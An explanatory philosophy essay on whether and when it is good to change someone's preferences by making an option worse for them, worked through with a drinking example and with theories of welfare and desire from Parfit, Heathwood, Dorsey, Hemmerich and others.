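# Changing a person's preferences by making one option worse for them

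## Two ways to change what someone prefers

A preference is a comparison between two options, such as tea and coffee, so changing how good either option is for the person can reverse it. *Raising* is changing a preference by making one option better for the person, as when someone learns to cook vegetables well and comes to prefer them to meat. *Lowering* is changing it by making one option worse, as when someone comes to prefer vegetables because they start to find meat disgusting.

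Suppose Nora drinks most evenings because an evening of drinking is worth 8 to her and a sober evening is worth 5. The numbers measure how well the evening goes for her. If something raised the sober evening to 9, she would stay sober and have an evening worth 9. If something lowered drinking to 4, she would also stay sober, but her evening would be worth only 5.

| | Drinking | Sober evening | Nora's choice | What she ends up with |
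|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 8 | 5 | Drinking | 8 |
| Raising the sober evening | 8 | 9 | Sober | 9 |
| Lowering the drinking | 4 | 5 | Sober | 5 |

Lowering leaves Nora worse off than raising would, and on these numbers it also leaves her worse off than no change at all. Lowering an option can never get a higher number for anyone who always picks the option with the highest number, because cutting one number can't increase the highest one. So if the 8 and the 5 were all that mattered, nobody would have a reason to lower anything for Nora's sake. The case for lowering has to rest on something the numbers leave out. They cover the evening but not what years of drinking do to her, and they may not match what she cares about when she thinks about her life with a clear head.

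### Preference, desire and welfare

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. It is subjective because it belongs to somebody, so if Nora prefers drinking to a quiet night, it does not follow that drinking is better. A desire has a single object. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) takes this distinction from psychology and treats a preference as a comparison between desires, each with its own intensity. Nora has the same preference whether she wants a drink badly and a quiet night mildly, or wants neither and finds drinking less dreary.

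Desires can also be likings or dislikings, and the difference matters for lowering. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, the philosopher Krister Bykvist (2007) uses the example of a headache. He dislikes headaches, so he prefers not having one to having one, but he is neutral about not having one. If wanting something only meant preferring it to its absence, people could improve their lives by acquiring new dislikes and then avoiding what they disliked. Bykvist therefore counts something as good for a person only if she actively favours it. On his account, a new disgust at alcohol would leave the value of Nora's sober evenings at 5.

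*Welfare*, or well-being, is how well a person's life goes for that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes it from moral value. A gift to charity can be morally good, but whether giving it was good for the giver is a separate question. Philosophers mostly sort theories of what welfare consists in into three groups, following Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), though *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues against his scheme and offers a broader one.

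Hedonism is the view that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain, both of which Jeremy Bentham measured by intensity and duration. For a hedonist, lowering takes some of the pleasure out of Nora's drinking or adds some nausea to it. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person any experiences she liked without her knowing that none of it was real. Many people would refuse to plug in, apparently because they want to write a novel, not just have the experience of writing one. Hedonists reply that people who chase pleasure directly tend to get less of it, so it is useful to believe that novels matter for their own sake, and the reluctance to plug in may be a by-product of that belief.

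According to desire theories, welfare consists in getting what one desires. The obvious version adds up a person's fulfilled desires over a lifetime. Parfit objected to it with the case of a drug that is free and always available. The drug gives no pleasure, but it creates a strong desire for more every morning, and going without it causes quite severe suffering. On the additive version, taking up the drug seems to make a person better off, because she gains a new desire and fulfils it every day, but few people believe that it does. Desire theorists have responded by giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole, or by counting only the desires a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts. If whole-life desires have priority, Nora's wish to be a certain kind of mother could outrank her nightly wish for wine.

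According to objective-list theories, some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for a person for reasons other than the pleasure they bring or the desires they satisfy. On this view, a sober evening with an old friend might be worth more than 5 to Nora even if it bores her. Critics call such theories elitist. Some defenders respond with a hybrid theory, in which the items on the list benefit a person only when she enjoys or wants them. Others include autonomy on the list, so changing Nora's tastes without her knowledge would itself count as a loss to her.

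A theory of welfare is not enough to determine what anyone may do to Nora. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone can hold a very demanding view of what is good for people and also think that nobody may interfere with them for their own good.

A person's *own values* are what she cares about on reflection. They can differ from what she craves in the moment, and also from what would give her the most welfare, as when someone gives up comfort for a cause. They often include *higher-order preferences*, which are preferences about which preferences to have or how those preferences may change, such as a smoker's wish that she did not prefer smoking. Voorhoeve argues in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* that such preferences are central to human life, because loving someone or being committed to ending poverty partly consists in wanting to go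 on caring. He imagines two gourmands who enjoy the same dishes to the same degree. One would gladly swap his taste for food for a taste for music and the other would not, but their choices of food would not reveal this difference.

### Why a ranking is not enough

The difference between raising and lowering disappears if one looks only at what Nora ranks above what. Before the change she ranks drinking first, and after either change she ranks sobriety first. Economists have often worked with rankings alone, ever since Vilfredo Pareto argued, at the start of the twentieth century, that nobody had an accurate way to measure quantities of pleasure. A ranking can carry numbers, but only under the rule

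u(sober) > u(drinking) if and only if Nora prefers sobriety to drinking,

and any numbers in the right order satisfy it. The pairs 9 and 8, 5 and 4, and 100 and 1 all represent the same ranking.

Measuring how strongly Nora prefers one option to another does not distinguish raising from lowering either. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, showed how to derive strengths of preference from choices between gambles. As on the Celsius scale, differences between the resulting numbers are meaningful but the zero point is arbitrary, so adding a constant to every number changes nothing. Raising leaves Nora with 9 for sobriety and 8 for drinking, while lowering leaves her with 5 and 4. Subtracting 4 from each number in the first pair gives the second, so both pairs represent the same preferences.

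A third option can help show which of the two changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who ranks three mustards A, B, C and then comes to like C better than A. If only C moved up, the new order is C, A, B. If only A moved down, below C, the new order is B, C, A. The position of B therefore suggests which mustard moved, but only if the person's liking for B didn't change. The order B, C, A could also result if A stayed as good as before and both B and C rose above it.

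The contrast requires a *level*, meaning how good an option is for the person on a scale that stays the same across the change. Bykvist uses small grids of numbers to show what goes wrong without levels. In one grid, a person could lead either of two lives. If she led the first, she would detest both lives equally, at −20 each. If she led the second, she would love both equally, at 20 each. She never prefers one to the other, so a theory based only on her preferences implies that the lives are equally good, although she would hate living one and love living the other.

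Another of Bykvist's grids produces a contradiction. If the person leads life 1, she is neutral about it (0) and dislikes life 2 (−2). If she leads life 2, she likes life 1 at 8 and life 2 at 6. She prefers life 1 whichever she leads, so if preferences determine what is better for her, life 1 is better. But she would be neutral about life 1 while living it and would like life 2 while living it, so if likings determine what is good for her, life 2 is good and life 1 is not, which means life 1 cannot be better. Bykvist avoids the contradiction by rating each life by the person's attitude while living it and ignoring the attitude she would have toward it if she led another life. His grids concern whole lives, but the same rule applied to Nora's evenings gives 9 after raising and 5 after lowering.

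The rule requires comparing how much Nora likes her evening after one change with how much she would have liked it after another. Bykvist acknowledges that such comparisons are controversial, and a person who thinks them meaningless cannot say that lowering leaves Nora with less than raising would. Most people make them without hesitation, for instance when they say that a friend has been happier since she took up running, and the Nora example depends on their being right to do so.

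### Four interventions that are easy to confuse

Suppose Nora's friends want her to stop drinking. They could change how she responds to wine by pairing it with something that makes her sick, until the smell alone puts her off. They could add an outside cost, such as a £50 fine for every evening she drinks. They could remove the option by clearing the house of alcohol. Or they could give her true information, such as that wine reacts badly with her tablets.

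Strictly speaking, a person's preference changes only when she evaluates an option differently while its consequences and her beliefs about them stay the same. Only the change in her response fits this definition.

Information can reverse a preference without changing the evaluations behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who prefers fluoride toothpaste because she believes it prevents cavities. If she stops believing that, she may drop the preference, even though she wants healthy teeth as much as before. In Richard Jeffrey's model of such cases, new information changes a person's preferences among uncertain options but not her preferences among fully described outcomes. Learning about the tablets would change Nora's preference in this way. It would not count as lowering, because wine on top of the tablets was just as bad for her before she knew about them.

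Removing the drink prevents Nora from satisfying her preference but does not change it. She still ranks drinking first and now has a *frustrated desire*, a desire for something that does not happen. She may in time stop wanting what she cannot have, like the fox who decided that the grapes were sour. Philosophers call the result an *adaptive preference*. It would be a further change, triggered by removing the drink.

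The forfeit is harder to classify because whether it changes Nora's preference depends on how her options are described. If they are "drinking" and "not drinking", her preference reverses once the forfeit applies. But people compare the results of their options. For example, someone choosing between wood and bricks will prefer wood if she wants to keep warm and bricks if she wants to build a shelter. Described by their results, Nora's options are "drinking and losing £50" and "staying sober and keeping it", and she may well have preferred the second all along. She still likes the taste of wine as much as before. The forfeit is therefore a form of lowering, because it makes the option of drinking worse for her, but it does not change her preferences in the strict sense. A penalty that stops people drinking is not by itself evidence that they have stopped wanting to.

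Some economists would go further and say that nothing belongs in the strict category. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that addiction, fashion and the effects of advertising can all be explained by changes in prices and income, while underlying tastes stay the same. Bodily changes are hard to reconcile with this view. Appetite varies with blood sugar, and it would be odd to say that a hungry person has merely learned something new about bread. Conditioned disgust at wine looks like the same kind of change. Disulfiram, a drug that makes people ill when they drink, is a less clear case, because the illness might alter the desire for alcohol or might just be a penalty for drinking it.

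### Who makes the change

Nora may act on herself, either by signing up to the forfeit in advance, which economists call a commitment device, or by trying to acquire the disgust. Elijah Millgram has doubted that people can give themselves genuine preferences in this way. He imagines a car salesman who makes himself like the useless extras he has to sell. After the salesman loses his job, the dealer offers him a car with all of them fitted, but he declines to act on his liking because he remembers where it came from. The objection seems weaker when someone lowers her liking for an option than when she raises it, because a person who remembers how she came to find wine revolting may still find it revolting.

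Another person may act with Nora's consent, as when a clinic conditions the disgust at her request. Consent has to cover the method as well as the result. Franklin and colleagues distinguish preferences about what one prefers from preferences about how one comes to prefer it. Nora could want very much to be sober and still object to using nausea to achieve it. She may also consent on Sunday morning to conditioning that takes effect on Friday night, when she would rather it did not.

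Or another person may act without her consent, for example if her husband secretly put something in her wine. One objection, which Franklin and colleagues take from the philosopher Ben Colburn, is that a person who is unaware of the process that changed her preferences cannot correctly understand why she has them. Her thanks afterwards would not necessarily justify what was done. Voorhoeve notes that changing someone's preferences by coercing her or subverting her thinking may discredit her later view of how well off she is.

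Even when someone's preferences change without coercion or trickery, the person before the change and the person after it disagree. Voorhoeve's example is Paul, a struggling artist, who rates possible lives from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. He gives 0.3 to a life as a successful banker with a banker's tastes, but if he became that banker, he would give it a 1. Judging that life by his current rating ignores how he would see it as a banker, while judging it by his later rating ignores his current interest in what he becomes.

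Paul would at least end up with a life he thought the best possible. Nora, if lowering works, ends up with an evening worth 5 and perhaps a clear memory of evenings worth 8. Suppose nobody knows how to make sobriety worth 9 to her, and people can only spoil the drink. May she do that, or may someone else do it for her? And should the answer depend on what she wants now, what she will want afterwards, or how well her life actually goes?

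## The view that only the resulting welfare counts

One way to answer is to compare how well Nora's life goes after the change with how well it would have gone without it. If she is better off, the change was good for her, and the means matter only through their effects. A taste she acquired from a drug counts the same as one she picked up on holiday, provided she enjoys it as much and the consequences are the same.

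### The standard view of prudence

Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence*, defends this approach for questions of prudence, which concern a person's own interest. On what he calls the Standard View of Prudence, a person has a prudential reason to do something if and only if it would bring about something good for her, and the reason is as strong as the good is large. So she has most reason to do whatever would be best for her, which sounds like a truism.

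If welfare consists in getting what one wants while one still wants it, a person can become better off either by changing the world to fit her desires or by changing her desires to fit the world. Heathwood thinks that both ways are equally good. The philosopher Dale Dorsey disagrees, and holds that a pilot would make a mistake if she took a pill to stop wanting to be an astronaut. Heathwood concedes in the abstract of *From the Perspective of Prudence* that Dorsey's answer may be more intuitive, but he considers his own more defensible.

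Heathwood's main example is Riesen, who has to choose a colour for his new house. Local rules allow white or grey, which cost the same and last equally well. Riesen has never cared about house colours before, but he now prefers white. If he thought about it for longer, he would come to prefer grey, and he will always be glad of whichever colour he picks. If a desire that an act creates could never count in favour of the act, it would be a mistake for Riesen to think for longer, because only the extra thinking would make him want grey. Heathwood finds this implausible and says that it doesn't matter what Riesen does. He deliberately keeps the example dull, with no mind-altering pill, lifelong ambition or option that looks like a greater achievement, because he suspects that these distort people's judgement about the pilot.

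In another of his cases, Steven has major depression and will spend the rest of his life in Fargo, North Dakota, where it is cold. Two drugs would cure him equally well, but one would make him prefer cold weather to warm, and the other would make him prefer warm weather to cold. He currently doesn't care about the weather, or even about whether he will later like the climate he lives in. It seems clear that he should take the drug that makes him prefer the cold, although the only reason to choose it over the other is a desire that the drug would create.

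Steven's case is easiest to accept if the drug makes him enjoy the cold. A drug that made him hate heat and left him indifferent to cold would also make him prefer cold weather to warm. It would spare him the frustration that the other drug would cause, but a Fargo winter would be no better for him than if he had stayed indifferent to both heat and cold. So Heathwood's argument is a good one for creating desires that the world will satisfy, but a much weaker one for making an option worse.

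The view also needs a rule about which desires to use when a person would have different ones in different outcomes. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, judges each outcome by the preferences the person would have in it, much as Bykvist does. He imagines choosing between staying at home to read *King Lear* and going to a party, neither of which he would regret. If he would be mildly glad to have gone to the party but very glad to have stayed in, his evening goes better if he stays in.

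The same reasoning applies to Nora. After lowering, she might be glad every evening that she isn't drinking and never miss it. Her gladness would not show that the change was good for her, since she might have been gladder without the change.

Heathwood accepts an uncomfortable consequence of this rule. In *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”* (2020), a billionaire offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you, and a pill that will gradually make you want all of them and stop missing your old life. The new life would fulfil far more of the desires you would have in it than your present life does. Heathwood says he would be better off accepting but wouldn't accept. He doesn't think refusing would be irrational, although he leaves open what would make it rational. So someone can measure self-interest entirely by resulting welfare and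 still deny that everyone must always choose what gives them the most welfare.

### Why lowering looks pointless

Let *a* be how good a sober evening is for Nora and *b* how good an evening of drinking is for her. If she picks whichever is better, she gets max(a, b), the larger of the two. Lowering the drinking by an amount *d* changes her welfare by

max(a, b − d) − max(a, b).

Lowering one number can't raise the highest one, so the change in her welfare is never positive. With a = 5, b = 8 and d = 4, the change is 5 − 8 = −3. Raising the sober evening by 4 instead changes her welfare by max(9, 8) − max(5, 8) = 1, and raising an option can never reduce her welfare.

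If Nora's welfare from drinking falls by 2, she still drinks and loses 2. If it falls by more than 3, she stays sober and loses 3, however unpleasant drinking has become. A drug that made wine taste slightly off and a drug that made her vomit would reduce her welfare by the same amount, as long as she never drank on either.

Someone who defends lowering on grounds of welfare must therefore deny at least one of the assumptions behind the formula. The most important is that Nora chooses what is best for her. Suppose she craves wine so much that she drinks even on evenings when drinking is worth only 3 to her. Making her stay sober would then raise her welfare from 3 to 5. But a person who doesn't reliably choose what is best for her may also drink despite the change. If lowering takes 4 off an evening worth 3 and she drinks anyway, she ends up at −1. The severity of the drug then matters a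 great deal, because she may experience its effects.

The formula also leaves out any harm an option does to a person who doesn't choose it. Nora gets the full 5 for a sober evening whether or not there is an open bottle in the fridge, although resisting the bottle may be unpleasant.

Finally, it leaves out later effects. Years of drinking may damage Nora's liver and her marriage, so an evening that is worth 8 at the time may reduce her welfare by more than 3 afterwards. Most people would probably give this reason first in favour of lowering. But if *a* and *b* included those harms and Nora chose by the totals, the formula would apply again and lowering would gain her nothing. A defender therefore has to argue either that Nora gives the later harms too little weight when she chooses, or that the lowering itself has a good effect that belongs to neither evening, such as her husband starting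 to trust her again because he knows she can't stand wine.

### Three ways of counting desires

So far the 8 and the 5 have measured welfare directly. If they measure how strongly Nora wants each evening, the result depends on how a desire theory turns desires into a total. Hemmerich (2023), in *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, gives formulas for the main options. Let D be the strength of a desire, and let S be 1 if the person gets what she desires and 0 if she doesn't. Adding over all her desires, her welfare could be:

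- the sum of D × S, which counts satisfied desires only (totalism)
- minus the sum of D × (1 − S), which counts frustrated desires only (anti-frustrationism)
- the first sum minus the second, without the minus sign in front of it (differentialism).

Nora can satisfy only one of her two desires each evening, and she satisfies the stronger one.

| | Desire to drink | Desire for a sober evening | Satisfied | Frustrated | Satisfied minus frustrated |
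|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 8 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Raising by 4 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Lowering by 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

If only satisfied desires count, raising is best and lowering is worst. If only frustrated desires count, lowering is best and raising is worst, because with raising Nora stays sober every evening while wanting a drink as much as ever. If both count, leaving her alone is best and the two changes tie.

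These results don't depend on the particular numbers. Nora's satisfied desire always has strength max(a, b) and her frustrated desire always has strength min(a, b). Lowering can't increase either one, so it never helps her if welfare is measured by the satisfied desire and never hurts her if it is measured by the frustrated desire. Two people who agree that welfare is about desires, and that only the resulting welfare matters, could therefore disagree about whether lowering ever makes her worse off.

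On the third count, Nora's welfare is the gap between her two desires, and equal amounts of raising and lowering produce the same gap if both reverse her choice. Like a scale with no fixed zero, this count doesn't change if 4 is added to both desires. That is awkward, because Heathwood, in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, describes the simplest form of the theory as counting fulfilment as good and frustration as bad, each according to the strength of the desire. The count does favour lowering if it goes far enough. If Nora lost her desire for wine altogether, she would have 5 satisfied and 0 frustrated, raising her score from 3 to 5.

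Hemmerich also discusses proportionalism, on which welfare is the share of a person's desires that she satisfies, weighted by strength. On this view, Nora's welfare is 8/13 (about 0.62) with no change, 9/17 (about 0.53) with raising and 5/9 (about 0.56) with lowering. Lowering is therefore better than raising, but leaving her alone is better than either.

Lowering Nora's desire to drink might go past indifference and produce disgust, say a desire of −10. The third formula counts an avoided aversion as a gain in welfare, so Nora would score 5 + 10 = 15 by staying sober. Hemmerich's example is someone who forms a strong aversion to eating blue apples and, by this formula, is better off for never eating one. The formula for frustration has the same flaw. For both formulas, Hemmerich describes the obvious repair of counting an avoided aversion as neutral, which fits Bykvist's view that being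 spared a headache is not a positive good. With the repair, a disgust at wine is worth exactly as much to a sober Nora as losing interest in it.

### Counting only frustration

The philosopher Christoph Fehige proposed the second count in 1998 and called it antifrustrationism. According to Fehige, having a satisfied preference is as good as not having the preference, other things being equal. He concludes that "we have obligations to make preferrers satisfied, but no obligations to make satisfied preferrers". Peter Singer once suggested a similar view, in which creating a desire puts a debit in a ledger and satisfying the desire only cancels it.

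Antifrustrationism would explain why someone might welcome losing a taste for something even if they got nothing in return. If Nora stopped wanting wine, she would seek fewer pleasures, but according to Fehige, losing the desire would not make her worse off.

The view also avoids a problem with the other counts. Hemmerich imagines Gertrude, who at 80 forms a desire to live past 70, then a desire to live past 65, and so on. Each desire is already satisfied when she forms it. If satisfied desires add to welfare, each one makes her better off, even if she feels no gladness or gratitude about her age. That is hard to believe, and Hemmerich accepts that someone might take it as an indirect reason to adopt antifrustrationism.

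Hemmerich nevertheless rejects antifrustrationism. In its simplest version, nobody's welfare can be above zero, so a very happy life with one weak unsatisfied desire is worse than no life. Fehige accepts this. Singer proposed setting the zero point lower, at some baseline amount of frustration, but admitted that this looks ad hoc.

Two of Hemmerich's other objections bear directly on lowering. In the first, Anna is so depressed that her only remaining desire is to lie in bed all day. She does so, and under antifrustrationism her welfare is therefore as high as possible. In the second, Beth is in prison and wants very much to be free. She could probably escape through a tunnel, but another inmate offers her a pill that is certain to remove her desire for freedom. If only her own frustration counts, she should take the pill, because the tunnel carries a small risk of failure. Most people would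 say that Beth should try the tunnel, and that fulfilling her wish to be free would be better for her than losing it.

Nora's case adds another difficulty. Removing her desire for sober evenings would also reduce her frustration to 0, and she would go on drinking untroubled. By the measure of frustration, this is better than lowering her desire to drink by 4, which leaves 4 points of frustration. Antifrustrationism therefore supports lowering desires in general, but gives no particular reason to lower the desire to drink. Anyone who thinks Nora should end up sober needs another reason, perhaps from her other desires or her health.

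### The drug and the machines

The main objection to judging by resulting welfare is that it seems to justify changes that almost nobody would want. The classic example is Parfit's addictive drug, which gives you a strong new desire for an injection every morning. Parfit uses it against theories that subtract frustrated desires from fulfilled ones. You would probably wish that you weren't addicted, but if that wish has a strength of 2 and the fulfilled morning desire has a strength of 10, then under these theories addiction makes you better off by 8 a day.

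Fehige's count leads to the opposite verdict. Satisfying the morning desires adds nothing, so only the frustrated wish counts, and the score is −2.

Parfit considers ignoring any desire that a person would prefer not to have, which would remove the morning desires from the sum. He rejects the idea because someone in agony strongly wants it to stop and would prefer not to have that desire, so the rule would imply that agony isn't bad for her. The rule would go wrong about aversive drugs for the same reason. Nora's unwanted craving for wine would stop counting, so she would lose nothing if it went away, but her desire for the nausea to end would stop counting too. The rule would then imply that lowering does her no harm, however sick it makes her.

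Parfit's own solution gives priority to whole-life desires. He calls them *global* preferences, allows them to be about part of a life considered as a whole, and counts only them. If Nora would prefer to lead a sober life, then on a global theory, lowering can benefit her even if it makes her evenings duller. But the theory gets this result by ignoring the 8 and the 5, so it can rank raising above lowering only if she also has a global preference about how much she enjoys her evenings. In his guide to Parfit's essay, Heathwood adds that global preferences are hard to distinguish from others, because someone who wants an injection this morning can consider this morning's injection as a whole too.

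Heathwood also doubts that the drug is bad. He finds it hard to imagine a person who strongly wants an injection, knows that she is getting it and still wants it while it happens, but feels no pleasure. Parfit's own theory of pleasure seems to rule this out, because it counts any experience as pleasant if the person wants it while having it. If the injections are pleasant and do no harm, the case looks more like one in which a friend introduces you to a food that you come to crave every day and can always get. This seems right, but people who dislike the drug may be reacting to the fact that Parfit injects you without asking, which the reply leaves out.

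Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, generalises the problem with a *preference adjustment machine*, which deletes all your unsatisfied preferences and creates very strong preferences for whatever is the case. If the last dinosaur died on a Tuesday, the machine gives you a very strong preference that it died on a Tuesday. Zinke uses the machine to argue against preference utilitarianism, the theory that an action is good if and only if it maximises everyone's preference satisfaction. On that theory, we would have a duty to plug ourselves and everyone else into the machine.

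A natural objection is that people have higher-order preferences against such tampering. Zinke replies that the machine can first remove people's wish that nobody interfere with their wishes, so that they no longer mind when it changes their other preferences.

The deletions are the most extreme form of lowering, and an antifrustrationist would consider them enough. But the machine's effect on Nora depends on what she is doing when she plugs in. If she is a drinker and her circumstances stay the same, the machine would remove her wish for sober evenings and make her delighted with the drinking.

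Never changing people's preferences isn't an attractive alternative. Zinke imagines a teenage daughter who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that no lessons will improve. It seems right to interest her in painting or sport. Zinke therefore considers a rule of satisfying a person's actual preferences where possible and changing them only where it isn't. The rule gives plausible answers about the daughter and the machine, but a preference utilitarian has no reason to adopt it, since it produces no more satisfaction than the machine does. The reasons for it seem to come from autonomy, or from the idea that people should shape their own preferences. It is also unclear how the rule applies to Nora. Her wish to drink is easy to satisfy, which is a reason not to change it, but she can't satisfy both that wish and her wish to be sober, and the rule doesn't settle which one to change.

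Forrester (2024), in *The desire machine*, uses a similar case against desire theories of individual welfare. Minor neurosurgery makes you want everything that happens. You return to your ordinary life and enjoy all of it, but you no longer have any motive to change anything, so you sink into lethargy. Unlike Nozick's experience machine, the operation involves no illusion, because you really do get what you want. Hedonism and desire theories both seem to imply that you should have it.

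### Which desires should count

Defenders of desire theories can accept the machines, as Heathwood accepts the new life in a new city. Most have instead looked for ways to discount the new desires, and their proposals have different consequences for lowering.

Heathwood, in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes being disposed to try to get something from being genuinely attracted to it, and counts only attraction as relevant to well-being. This could help a defender of lowering. If Nora heads for the wine every evening but finds it has little appeal, the 8 measures how strongly she is disposed to drink, and drinking might be worth only 2 to her. The proposal helps less with the machines, which could presumably produce genuine attractions too. Hemmerich similarly points out that a person can be genuinely attracted to the truth of an elegant equation, yet it seems far-fetched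 that she benefits from its being true.

Another proposal accepts only changes that make a person's desires more coherent. The desire machine fails this test because it replaces most of what you care about at once. Nora might pass it if losing her taste for wine brought her cravings into line with her wish to be sober, although losing the wish instead would also remove the conflict. Forrester objects that a person with no desires at all is perfectly coherent, and that growing up was no mistake even though an adult's desires are hardly a coherent extension of those he had at five. Forrester also argues that the test could show at most that you ought not to enter the machine. It would not refute the claim that you would be better off inside, which is what a theory of welfare has to explain.

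Forrester's own solution is that desires can be *fitting* or unfitting. Fear is fitting if its object can harm you, and belief is fitting if it is true. Similarly, he argues, a desire presents its object as good and is fitting to the extent that the object is desirable. A satisfied desire adds to welfare in proportion to its fit as well as its strength. The machine would make you want every injustice in the world, but on his view satisfying such unfitting desires does you little or no good.

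The drawback is that welfare no longer depends only on what a person wants. Forrester softens this by allowing that what is fitting to want can vary between individuals. For example, it is fitting for his dog to want dog food and unfitting for him. But someone still has to judge how desirable drinking is for Nora, and she may disagree.

Suppose that her desire to drink has a fit of 0.4 and her desire for a sober evening has a fit of 0.8, and that she still acts on whichever desire is stronger. Then her satisfied desires give her

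- 8 × 0.4 = 3.2 with no change
- 9 × 0.8 = 7.2 after raising
- 5 × 0.8 = 4.0 after lowering.

Lowering now makes Nora better off, because the strength of a preference now differs from its value and she no longer chooses what is best for her. The result depends heavily on the weights. If drinking had a fit of 0.6, her evenings would be worth 4.8 with no change, and lowering would again make her worse off. In general, lowering helps only if drinking is less than five eighths as fitting as sobriety, and raising by the same amount always helps more.

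It also matters whether the new attitude fits its object. If wine is pleasant but Nora wants it far too much, wanting it less would bring her closer to seeing it correctly. Being revolted by it would be a mistake in the other direction, like being afraid of a harmless spider. Forrester's formula counts satisfied desires and doesn't penalize unfitting aversions, but his comparison of desire with fear and belief suggests that disgust can be inaccurate too. So his theory could support weakening Nora's desire for wine until it matches what wine is worth to her. Making her disgusted by wine would need some other justification, such as that nothing milder stops her drinking.

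## The view that a person's existing desires set the standard

Forrester's theory depends on a judgement about how desirable drinking is, which Nora may not share. An alternative is to judge a change to her desires by her *existing desires*, meaning those she has before the change. On this view, a desire that the change would create can't help to justify it. If Nora took a drug that made her love sober evenings, her new love of them wouldn't be a reason for having taken it.

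### The pilot and the pill

Dale Dorsey's *Preferences and Prudential Reasons* (2018) describes Faith, a highly regarded Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She has the skill and the training, and she would pass the one set of tests that remains. Instead of taking the tests, she could take a pill that would permanently make her prefer to stay a pilot, and she would want this as much as she now wants to be an astronaut. Dorsey thinks that, for her own sake, she ought to become an astronaut.

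Dorsey's argument is about what can be a reason, not about whether the pill would make Faith worse off. In his later book, *A Theory of Prudence* (2021), he accepts that she would do equally well either way. The fact that Faith would still be a pilot could count in favour of the pill only if she wanted to be a pilot, and she will want that only if she takes the pill. Dorsey holds that a fact can't count in favour of an act if the person would have to perform the act for the fact to become a reason.

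Suppose Dorsey is wrong about this, and all the desires Faith ever has count towards her reasons. Then whichever choice she made would turn out to be justified. If she became an astronaut, she would have had good reason to do so and no reason to take the pill. If she took the pill, she would spend decades wanting to be a pilot, so she would have had most reason to take it.

Heathwood reconstructs Dorsey's positive view as the claim that a person has a prudential reason to do something if and only if it would bring about a thing that is, was or will be good for her *whether or not she does it*. Past and future desires count as well as present ones, as long as they don't depend on the choice. So if Faith were going to lose interest in space next year anyway, that would matter to what she has prudential reason to do.

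On this view, someone could therefore have most prudential reason to choose the life in which she is worse off, if the other life would be better only because she would want different things in it. Dorsey calls taking the pill *aprudent*, meaning that no reason of self-interest counts for or against it. In a note to *Preferences and Prudential Reasons*, he adds that failing to become an astronaut is a separate act, and an imprudent one.

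Heathwood thinks it is paradoxical that prudence could advise against what is best for a person, and he shows that Dorsey's verdict doesn't require this. Henry Sidgwick described a theory on which a person's future good is what she would now want on the whole if she accurately foresaw and fully imagined the results of everything she could do. Faith now wants to be an astronaut more than she wants to be a contented pilot. On Sidgwick's theory, becoming an astronaut is therefore better for her, so prudence doesn't have to advise against what is best for her.

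Heathwood also rejects the verdict. In his variant of the case, further thought takes the place of the pill. Faith prefers to become an astronaut, but if she thought about it a little longer, she would come to prefer being a pilot and would go on preferring it. As before, one option satisfies her existing desire, and the other replaces it with a desire that she would also satisfy. Dorsey's rule therefore seems to imply that it would be a mistake for her to keep thinking, although most people consider it prudent to take time over a big decision.

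Heathwood stipulates that Faith already has all the relevant information and can imagine both lives fully. This rules out the reply that thinking longer just helps her discover what she wanted all along. It is hard to be sure that anyone can picture such a person, because reflection usually changes someone's mind by making her notice something. The case of Riesen's house is more convincing, since it is easy to believe that there was nothing about grey paint left for him to discover.

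*Hidden Desires* (Yu 2022) gives other counterexamples. Someone who has never tried Burmese food would rather have Japanese food. If she tried Burmese food, she would love it and want it much more than Japanese food. She seems to have some reason to try it, but on Dorsey's view she can't have a prudential reason to change what is good for her. In the second example, a man with no musical talent wants to be a violinist. If he tried, he would have very low self-esteem and struggle to earn a living. He is gifted at engineering, and as an engineer he would be happy and able to support himself. He seems to have a reason to replace his ambition.

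Dorsey can answer these examples by pointing to other desires the person already has. The diner presumably wants to eat food she enjoys, and the would-be violinist presumably wants to pay his rent and think well of himself. Changing the narrower desire would help to satisfy these. Yu's third example, a man who strongly wants to be taller, is harder to answer this way. Nothing can make him taller, but he would be better off if he wanted to be the height he is.

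Dorsey allows that welfare might generate weak reasons of its own, strong enough to justify giving up a whim that a person can't satisfy. He also doubts that a whim represents the person's values. He keeps to his main view for desires that a person cares a lot about. A man who minds a great deal about his height would then have no prudential reason to come to like it merely because he could satisfy that new preference.

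### Satisfying desires or creating them

The philosopher Brian Barry drew the distinction behind this dispute in 1989. John Rawls had complained that people who value the satisfaction of desires must be ready to abandon any attachment or loyalty whenever new ones promise more satisfaction. Barry replied that Rawls had misread the idea, which is that it is good for people to satisfy the wants they actually have, not to have as many satisfied wants as possible. Jan Narveson had similarly said of population that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. In Barry's version, we favour satisfying the desires people have but are neutral about creating new desires that will be satisfied.

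The view's appeal shows in an example of Fehige's, in which we paint a tree beside the Sydney Opera House red and then give Kate a pill that makes her want it to be red. It is hard to believe that we have done her a favour. A more general argument starts from a difference between beliefs and desires: beliefs are supposed to fit the world, whereas the world is supposed to fit our desires. Changing someone's desires to match the world therefore looks like cheating, much as it would be backwards to rearrange the world to make her beliefs true. Connie Rosati adds that what is good for a person has to suit her. A surgeon or a sect could make someone care about almost anything, but that would be changing the person to suit the goods.

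On the other side, introducing a friend to a dish or hobby that she comes to love seems to benefit her. Barry's idea also makes it hard to explain why death is bad for a newborn, or for a carefree teenager with no desires about the distant future, since most of what would make their lives good would satisfy desires they don't have yet. And it is clearly bad to give someone a new desire that she will never satisfy. It is odd for new desires to count when they are frustrated but not when they are satisfied.

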